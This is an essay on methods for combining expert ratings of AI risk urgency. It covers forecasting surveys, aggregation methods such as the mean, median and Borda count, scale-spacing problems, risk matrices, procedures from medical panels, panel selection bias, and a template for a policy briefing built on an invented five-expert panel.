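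In LEAP's question about smaller events, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that, if it comes, it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, which is inside the range of the Delphi estimates. Multiplying medians is rough, and the 25% may not have been conditional, in which case it is itself the chance by 2031. A looser definition can therefore account for most of the gap between 0.3% and 21.5%.

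That may not explain the whole gap. LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths and can come from any kind of AI failure, so its probability should be well above the Delphi figure for any one risk, but the two are about the same. Some of the remaining gap may come from intangible harms, which the LEAP question leaves out, and some from who answered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consists of specialists without forecasting records, who may be less well calibrated than forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters do. They describe their figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The tournament's AI questions are some evidence on the other side, since the specialists' higher numbers were closer to the truth there, but those questions were about test scores, which are very different from events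 that kill a million people.

The Delphi estimates can be partly checked in September 2030. The panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual and the other six at least 5%, so the expected number that reach catastrophe is at least 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1, even if the risks are linked. If none has led to a catastrophe by then, the panel will look too pessimistic, but the evidence won't be conclusive, because linked risks tend to occur together or not at all. Governments may also have acted by then, in which case the business-as-usual forecast can't be tested.

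### Why a rating needs a date

LEAP has begun to repeat its questions, which shows how quickly experts' views change. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are a level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

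The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are small changes for nine months in which AI advanced quickly. Individuals moved more than the averages did because many of their changes cancelled out, with 15% of participants rising by more than a level and 11% falling by more than a level. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

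Near-term forecasts went out of date much faster. Experts in the same survey forecast how long a software task, measured in skilled human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3.1 hours. More than four fifths of the rise expected by the end of the year had happened in 18 days.

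An urgency rating depends on what the expert believes is at stake and how much time they think is left. The first belief may hardly change in a year, but the second can be out of date within weeks. Ratings from interviews spread over several months may therefore differ because they were given at different times, not because the experts disagree. An interviewer who records the date of each rating can at least check whether the later ones are higher.

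Conditional answers stay useful for longer because readers can reuse them when their expectations change, without new interviews. In LEAP's ninth survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. A reader who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and treats every other case as slow, gets 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.08%, or about 0.26%. If later events lead them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their estimate rises to about 0.63%.

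## How should policymakers combine ratings from interviews?

Even when every rating has a date, an official has to combine them, and the method of calculation can determine which risk ranks first. The invented panel of five experts is a good test because sensible methods give different results for it. This table repeats the panel's scores and adds each expert's average and spread (the standard deviation of the three scores).

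| Expert | Risk X | Risk Y | Risk Z | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| E | 6 | 7 | 4 | 5.7 | 1.5 |

### Sensible methods, different winners

Averaging the scores puts X first, but other methods split between X and Y.

| Method | X | Y | Z | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
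| Mean | 7.4 | 6.6 | 4.8 | X |
| Median | 8 | 7 | 4 | X |
| Mean, after subtracting each expert's own average | 1.13 | 0.33 | −1.47 | X |
| The same, after also dividing by each expert's own spread | 0.32 | 0.61 | −0.93 | Y |
| Borda count | 6 | 8 | 1 | Y |
| Mean without expert D | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.5 | Y |

The difference between two means depends on how far apart each expert's scores are. Four experts rated Y one point above X, and D rated X eight points above Y, so X's total is 8 − 4 = 4 points higher and its mean is 0.8 higher. If D had given Y a 5 instead of a 1, X and Y would have tied.

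The median, which people often recommend because one extreme score can't move it far, is also higher for X here. X's median is B's 8 and Y's is E's 7, so the comparison is between a generous expert and a more severe one. A better method is to find the gap between each expert's scores for X and Y, then take the median of the five gaps, which puts Y one point ahead.

Subtracting each expert's average corrects for experts who score everything high, but it lowers all three of an expert's scores by the same amount, so the gaps between them stay the same. Dividing by each expert's spread changes the gaps. D's eight-point gap shrinks to 1.8, while the other four gaps add up to 3.3, so Y comes out ahead. But dividing by the spread can also exaggerate small differences. An expert who thinks three risks are almost equally urgent, and scores them 8, 8 and 9, ends up with a gap of 1.7 between the last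 two, nearly as large as D's.

A Borda count uses only the order of each expert's scores. With three risks, an expert's most urgent risk gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets none. Y gets 2 points from each of four experts and nothing from D, so it beats X by 8 to 6. The method's weakness is that the result for X and Y can depend on which other risks are listed. If the interviewer adds three more risks, which D places between X and Y and the other four experts place below both, D's ranking gives X five points more than Y, and the other four together give Y four points more than X. X then wins by 21 to 20, although no expert has changed their mind about X or Y.

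All six methods put Z last, so on this panel's evidence an official can be fairly comfortable addressing Z third and should spend the remaining effort on X and Y. It also helps to write down the main method before the ratings arrive. Otherwise, people can choose whichever method favors the problem they want funded, such as the mean for X or the Borda count for Y, and still sound reasonable.

### What D's transcript could settle

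The order of X and Y depends on why D gave Y a 1. No calculation can settle that, but D's transcript might.

Suppose D told the interviewer that engineers are already replacing the part that causes risk Y and will finish by spring. Then D may know something that the other four don't, and counting D as one vote in five would waste that knowledge. The official should ask the engineers. If D is right, waiting would do little harm, and the interviewer should tell the other four and ask them to rate the risk again. If D is wrong, D's rating of 1 rests on a factual mistake, and there is a good case for setting it aside.

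Suppose instead that D said Y was "a bit behind the other two" and used only 1s, 2s, 9s and 10s throughout the interview. Then the gap mostly reflects how D uses the scale, and D's ranking is better evidence than D's scores. Vignettes would also have exposed this habit, if the interviewer had included any. If D said that Y is a matter for companies and not for governments, then D answered a different question from the others.

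If the transcript doesn't contain the answer, a ten-minute call to D probably will provide it. If D can't be reached, policymakers should report that four of the five experts put Y slightly ahead and one put X far ahead for unknown reasons.

### Steps of unequal size

Unequal steps can also reverse the order of two averages, as the first section showed. There is a quick way to find out whether they could do so for two particular risks. Sort each risk's scores from lowest to highest and compare them position by position:

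- X: 5, 6, 8, 9, 9
- Y: 1, 6, 7, 9, 10
- Z: 2, 3, 4, 7, 8

X's lowest, middle and highest ratings are each higher than Z's, so X has a higher average than Z whatever the sizes of the steps between ratings, as long as a higher number still means greater urgency. X's lowest and middle ratings are also higher than Y's, but Y has the higher top rating. Y's average is therefore higher than X's if the step from 9 to 10 is larger than the four steps from 1 to 5 and the step from 7 to 8 combined.

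Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, make this point about happiness surveys, in which people choose between answers such as "very happy" and "pretty happy". They argue that with large samples, the sorted answers of two groups almost always cross somewhere, as those for X and Y do, so some order-preserving change to the scale will reverse the ranking of the averages. They reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research with changes they consider plausible.

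X's lead over Y in the means would survive typical unevenness in the spacing of the scale, though not by much, assuming that all five experts space the scale alike. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure unevenness with an index that is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. By their formula, the least uneven spacing that gives X and Y equal means has an index of about 0.23. In that spacing, the step from 9 to 10 is five times as large as each of the steps from 1 to 5. When Kaiser and Lepinteur asked American and British adults to space out the points of a life-satisfaction scale with sliders, the average index was about 0.17.

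*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) is the best-known defence of treating the steps on a rating scale as equal. Kaiser and Oswald used about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia to test whether people who gave a low satisfaction score one year took action the next, by moving house, leaving a partner, changing jobs or going into hospital. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction score predicted the action better than a set of facts such as income, education and marital status. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a drop from 8 to 7 went with roughly the same rise in the chance of taking action as a drop from 5 to 4.

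*Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the predictive power of ratings doesn't show that people have a reliable numerical scale for their feelings. It points out that the number of Beach Boys records a person has bought would predict arthritis, because older people bought more of them, but isn't a measure of health. The argument is right about what the scores measure, but it's a weaker objection to using them. An official who needs a rough order of risks can use ratings without knowing what they correspond to in the mind, provided that treating the steps between ratings as equal doesn't mislead very often. *A Happy Probability* (2024) asks how close ratings come to having equal steps, which is a more useful question than whether they have them.

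Pedersen and colleagues warn that if funders rank research grant applications by average score, the order can depend on the scale. They recommend medians and geometric means, but geometric means can have the same problem. Scores of 2 and 8 have a higher geometric mean than 3 and 5, but a lower one if someone relabels the 8 as 5.5. Medians fully avoid the problem only with an odd number of experts. With twenty interviews, the usual median is the average of the tenth and eleventh scores in ranked order, so uneven steps on the scale can affect it too.

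In most interview studies, uneven steps between ratings are probably a smaller problem than the choice of experts or chance. They matter when two averages are close and the sorted scores cross, which an analyst can check in a minute.

### Multiplied scores

Averaging ratings requires equal steps between the points on the scale, and multiplying them also requires a true zero. O'Brien and colleagues multiply importance by tractability to get a promise score with a maximum of 25, reasoning that an area has to do well on both to deserve priority.

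If the same five answers were numbered 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the bottom of their top 15 would change. Research on how language models reason ranks 12th (5.00 × 3.50 = 17.5), and work on evaluation methods ranks 14th (4.14 × 4.20 = 17.4). Subtracting 1 from each rating reverses their order, with 4.00 × 2.50 = 10.0 for the first and 3.14 × 3.20, or just over 10.0, for the second. The change is tiny and affects near-ties, but it always works against areas whose two ratings are far apart. Access control, with 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, scores 13.1, while an imaginary area with 3.6 for both scores 13.0. On the 0-to-4 numbering, the imaginary area scores higher, 6.8 to 6.6.

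A very high score on one rating can also hide a middling score on the other. O'Brien and colleagues list research on how language models reason both among the 15 most promising areas and among those that are highly important but not tractable on the proposed budget. They say that the top 15 all averaged at least 4 on both ratings, but this area averaged 3.50 for tractability and the one ranked 11th averaged 3.86.

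Multiplying the averages can also produce a score that no expert believes. Suppose one expert rates an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another rates it 1 and 5. Each expert's product is 5, but both averages are 3, so the area gets a promise score of 9. To avoid this, an analyst can multiply each expert's two ratings and then average the products.

Risk managers have long argued about multiplied scores, because many organisations use a risk matrix, a table that turns ratings for frequency and severity into a priority level. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). They can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

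A risk matrix can rank two hazards in the wrong order. Suppose it divides probability and severity, which both run from 0 to 1, into five equal bands numbered 1 to 5, and multiplies the two band numbers to get a score. A hazard with a probability of 0.41 and a severity of 0.41 falls in band 3 for both and scores 9. A hazard with a probability of 0.39 and a severity of 0.59 falls in bands 2 and 3 and scores 6. But the expected harm, which is probability times severity, is about 0.17 for the first hazard and 0.23 for the second.

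Such errors are most common when the more probable hazards are the less severe. Cox proves that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random in such cases. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) collects more examples, both artificial and real, including one of Cox's about leaks under an American military standard.

Cox's criticisms apply only partly to the promise score. O'Brien and colleagues don't sort areas into bands after averaging, so they lose less information than a matrix does. But the same compression happens earlier, when each expert chooses one of five levels of agreement. An expert who thinks that 10 million dollars has a 10% chance of solving one problem and a 60% chance of solving another may answer "Disagree" and "Agree", which count as 2 and 4. The second chance is six times the first, but the score only doubles. Quite a few of the areas also seem to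 combine high importance with low tractability, where products of the two scores are least reliable.

To judge urgency, it is better to multiply only quantities that experts have stated in real units. For example, multiplying the increase in the chance of a theft from a year's delay by the harm a theft would do gives the expected harm of the delay. If the experts have given only ratings, an official can compare importance and tractability side by side without multiplying them. O'Brien and colleagues make this easy by publishing both sets of ratings.

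### Two procedures from medicine

Doctors have used panel ratings to make decisions for decades. In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, panellists rate from 1 to 9 how well a treatment suits a specific kind of patient. They rate alone, then meet to discuss the spread of ratings, and rate again. The moderator doesn't push them to agree.

The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method uses the median rating and a rule for disagreement instead of an average. A treatment is "appropriate" if the median is 7 to 9, "uncertain" if it is 4 to 6 and "inappropriate" if it is 1 to 3. But if the panel disagrees, the treatment is uncertain whatever the median. A panel of eight to ten disagrees when at least three people rate the treatment 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9. The minimum on each side rises to four people for panels of 11 to 13 and five for panels of 14 to 16.

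Suppose nine experts answer 1, 2, 2, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9. The median is 7, in the top band, but the verdict is "uncertain" because three experts are in the bottom band and six are in the top. Another nine answer 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7. Both panels have an average of 5.9 and the same verdict, although the first is sharply divided and the second mostly agrees on a middling rating. A version of this method for diagnostic procedures from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, separates the two cases by adding "with disagreement" to the first panel's label and setting its score to 5. The label is an improvement, but the score seems a mistake, since nobody in the first panel gave a rating from 3 to 6.

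The bands also depend on experts using the scale in the same way. The invented panel has only five members, so the disagreement rule is applied here with a minimum of two people on each side. It flags Z, which A and B scored 8 and 7 and C and D scored 3 and 2. But A, B and C all think Z is the least urgent of the three risks, so much of the apparent disagreement could come from some experts scoring more generously than others. The rule treats Y as agreed because only D scored it low, although the panel is divided on it in substance. An official who copies the rule should therefore apply it to the gaps between each expert's scores for different risks, as well as to the scores themselves.

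The discussion may be the most useful part to copy. Panellists sometimes disagree because they have different patients in mind, so the moderator splits the description in two and asks for new ratings. Sometimes the disagreement follows professions, with heart specialists favouring one procedure and heart surgeons another. The moderator asks an outlier how one should approach a patient with this problem, rather than why their rating differs. Occasionally the outlier realises that the rating was a slip. An interviewer could ask D the same kind of question.

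The method also distinguishes an appropriate treatment, whose benefits outweigh its risks, from a necessary one, which it would be wrong not to give. Interviewers could similarly ask first whether work on a risk is worthwhile, and then whether it would be wrong to delay it for two years.

Medical panels use a nine-point scale differently in GRADE, a system for grading evidence and writing guidelines. Under the GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook*, panel members rate how important each possible outcome of a treatment is to the decision. Scores of 7 to 9 mean "critical", 4 to 6 "important, but not critical" and 1 to 3 "of limited importance". Panels normally leave outcomes in the lowest band out of the evidence summary and base the recommendation mainly on the critical ones.

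The panel uses the ratings to choose which outcomes to look at, then makes its decision by weighing benefits and harms. It rates the outcomes twice, before and after seeing the evidence. A panel on screening for aneurysms (dangerous bulges in an artery) might begin by rating deaths from all causes as critical. If the evidence then shows a large fall in deaths from aneurysms but is too limited to establish a fall in deaths overall, the panel may accept the first result as convincing enough and no longer rate deaths from all causes as critical.

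Two other rules from the handbook suit interviews well. The first is that panels should choose outcomes because they matter, even if nobody has studied them, and leave an empty row in the table for each unstudied outcome. In an interview study, an empty row would mark a risk that the interviewer never raised, so that readers don't mistake a missing rating for a low one. The second is that ratings should reflect the perspective of the people affected. Flood experts can judge how fast the water is rising, but residents can better judge how bad it would be to leave home.

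### Counting what people said

Many interview studies have no ratings to combine, so their writers count opinions instead, as Field and colleagues do with "20 of 25." A count is more precise than "most interviewees," which could mean 13 people or 24, and it keeps a writer from building a case on two vivid quotations. But readers can mistake a count for a poll. If the 25 had been a random sample of AI researchers, the true share would probably lie between about 61% and 91%. They weren't a random sample, so even that wide range is unreliable.

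The effect of recruitment may not be enormous, though. Five of the 25 participants fell outside the worried group, and the sceptics were mostly academics. If four of those five were academics, then five of the nine academics (56%) and 15 of the other 16 participants (94%) were in the worried group. If four fifths of all AI researchers were academics with the same split of views, the overall worried share would be about 63%, which is lower than the sample's 80% but still a majority. Publishing separate counts for companies and universities would let readers do this calculation with real figures.

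A count also depends on how finely the coder divides the answers. Karanam, of University College London, describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Only 3.4% of answers fell under existential risk, which was not among the ten most common concerns, and Karanam calls this a corrective to media hype. The most common category, malicious use, had 10.6%. But the list separates existential risk from alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). If no answer counts twice, these four categories add up to 10.4%, almost as much as malicious use. Combining categories also raises the share for misuse, since nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

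Karanam acknowledges that coding by hand involves judgement, and notes that more people worried about control than about extinction. The survey shows that few researchers name extinction first, but not how many consider it a serious possibility, because each person named a top worry. The median researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey gave extinction or something similarly bad a 5% chance, and someone who believes that can easily worry more about fraud.

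A more careful way to report interview findings is to attach a level of confidence to each one. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* defines confidence, for reviews of interview studies and similar research, as how far a finding is "a reasonable representation of the phenomenon of interest". Reviewers using the GRADE-CERQual tool start from high confidence and lower it to moderate, low or very low if they have concerns about how well researchers did the studies, how well the finding fits the data behind it, whether there is enough rich data, or how closely the people and setting match the reader's question.

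GRADE-CERQual is designed for findings that draw on several studies, but its four questions also work for a single study. For example, they can be used to assess the claim that AI researchers see automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Nobody checked how consistently the team sorted the transcripts, and the claim fits the data imperfectly because many of the 20 researchers had doubts about explosive growth. The data are rich, though, and they are relevant for an official who asks what well-informed researchers fear, but much less so for one who asks how soon to act. A fair grade might be moderate confidence that many researchers who have thought about the risk are very worried, and low confidence that they think it is urgent.

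### Who is on the panel

No method of averaging can correct for a panel that leans one way. In February 2026, before a private summit on existential risk, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the 5% from Grace and colleagues' much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers. Two years of fast progress in AI may explain some of the difference, but much of it is probably selection, as the organisers acknowledge. People who think the danger is small rarely work on preventing it, and are even less likely to be invited to such a summit. The results also include only respondents who agreed to let others see their answers.

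Critics also objected that the guests came largely from one intellectual circle. The survey's clearest result was that 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more resources to go to preventing people from using AI to seize power. Prominent members of the circle had argued for this in widely read memos before the summit. The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading the memos, and that many had thought about the question long before. Recording when each person answered, and whether they had opened the memos, would have done much to settle the dispute.

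A panel selected for concern may still be right to worry, since people who work on a danger every day usually know more about it. But the panel's overall level of alarm adds little information, because the organisers could have predicted most of it from whom they invited. Results that the selection wouldn't predict are more informative. For example, these 59 people leaned very slightly against putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (an average of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). Even this result needs careful interpretation, because one critic suggested that some respondents imagined a fixed budget, in which more for one cause means less for another, while others simply wanted more of everything.

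The average of −0.14 also hid a split. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. An official who saw only the average would think the group was indifferent and miss the most useful lesson, that the priority people give to misaligned AI depends on how much time they think is left.

Showing ratings by group also gives readers figures that don't depend on how many experts of each kind were interviewed. Suppose specialists on a risk give it an average of 9 and experts in neighbouring fields give it an average of 5. The overall average is 8 for a panel of 15 specialists and 5 other experts, 7 for an even panel, and 6 for a panel of 5 specialists and 15 others, although the group averages are the same in all three.

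Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) planned for a mixed panel in *Governing rapid technological change*, their study of European AI policy. They invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Only 22 answered the first round, including eight academics and two people from business, which shows that careful invitations don't guarantee a balanced set of answers. The researchers publish that breakdown and warn readers about the shortage of business views. They also let new experts join in the second round because they were looking for disagreements rather than consensus. One critic of the summit survey suggested a harder test of breadth, asking whether the organisers invited the sharpest critics of the prevailing view from each camp.

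### From the interviews to the briefing

Here is one way to put all of this to work with about twenty interviews.

1. **Fix the question and the main method.** Ask about starting work now compared with starting in two years, with labels for 1, 5 and 10. Choose the main method of combining the scores before the first interview.
2. **Ask for a range and reasons.** Get the lowest and highest reasonable ratings as well as the main one. Ojanen and colleagues put a text box under every scored question, and the comments helped them to spot questions whose wording had spoiled the numbers. Respondents also told them that the ranking questions were hard because many options seemed equally important, so let experts declare ties.
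3. **Show every score, by group.** Twenty dots fit on a few lines. Avoid replacing them with a verdict such as "high consensus". In Ojanen and colleagues' study that label required more than 80% of answers on the same side of the scale, and with 22 respondents, 18 people are enough and 17 are not.
4. **Try to break the order.** Compare the mean, the median and the rankings, then leave out each expert in turn. In the invented panel, X keeps the highest mean unless the analyst leaves out D.
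5. **Read the transcripts that matter.** Start with the experts who change the order, and then read two or three from the middle, since people who agree on a 7 may have reasons that conflict. An analyst who has tested experts on questions with known answers could also give more weight to those who did well, as Cooke's method does, but few interview studies will have the time.
6. **Date the result.** Give the first and last day of the interviews, and name an event that should prompt a new round.

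Applied to the invented panel, with invented facts to go with it, the result might read like this:

Between 1 and 19 February 2027, interviewers asked five experts how urgent it is to start work on three risks now, compared with starting in two years (1 = waiting does no harm, 10 = waiting makes most of the harm unavoidable). Four, two from companies and two from universities, rated Y highest, X one point lower and Z lowest. The fifth, from a regulator, gave X a 9, Z a 2 and Y a 1, because engineers are already replacing the part that causes Y. The engineers confirm this for two of the three sites but have no date for the third. Scores ran from 5 to 9 for X, 1 to 10 for Y and 2 to 8 for Z. X has the highest average, Y comes first in most rankings, and Z comes last by every method. All five experts work on these risks, so their scores are a poor guide to how urgent these risks are compared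 with other problems. Interviewers should ask again if the work at the third site begins, or by September at the latest.
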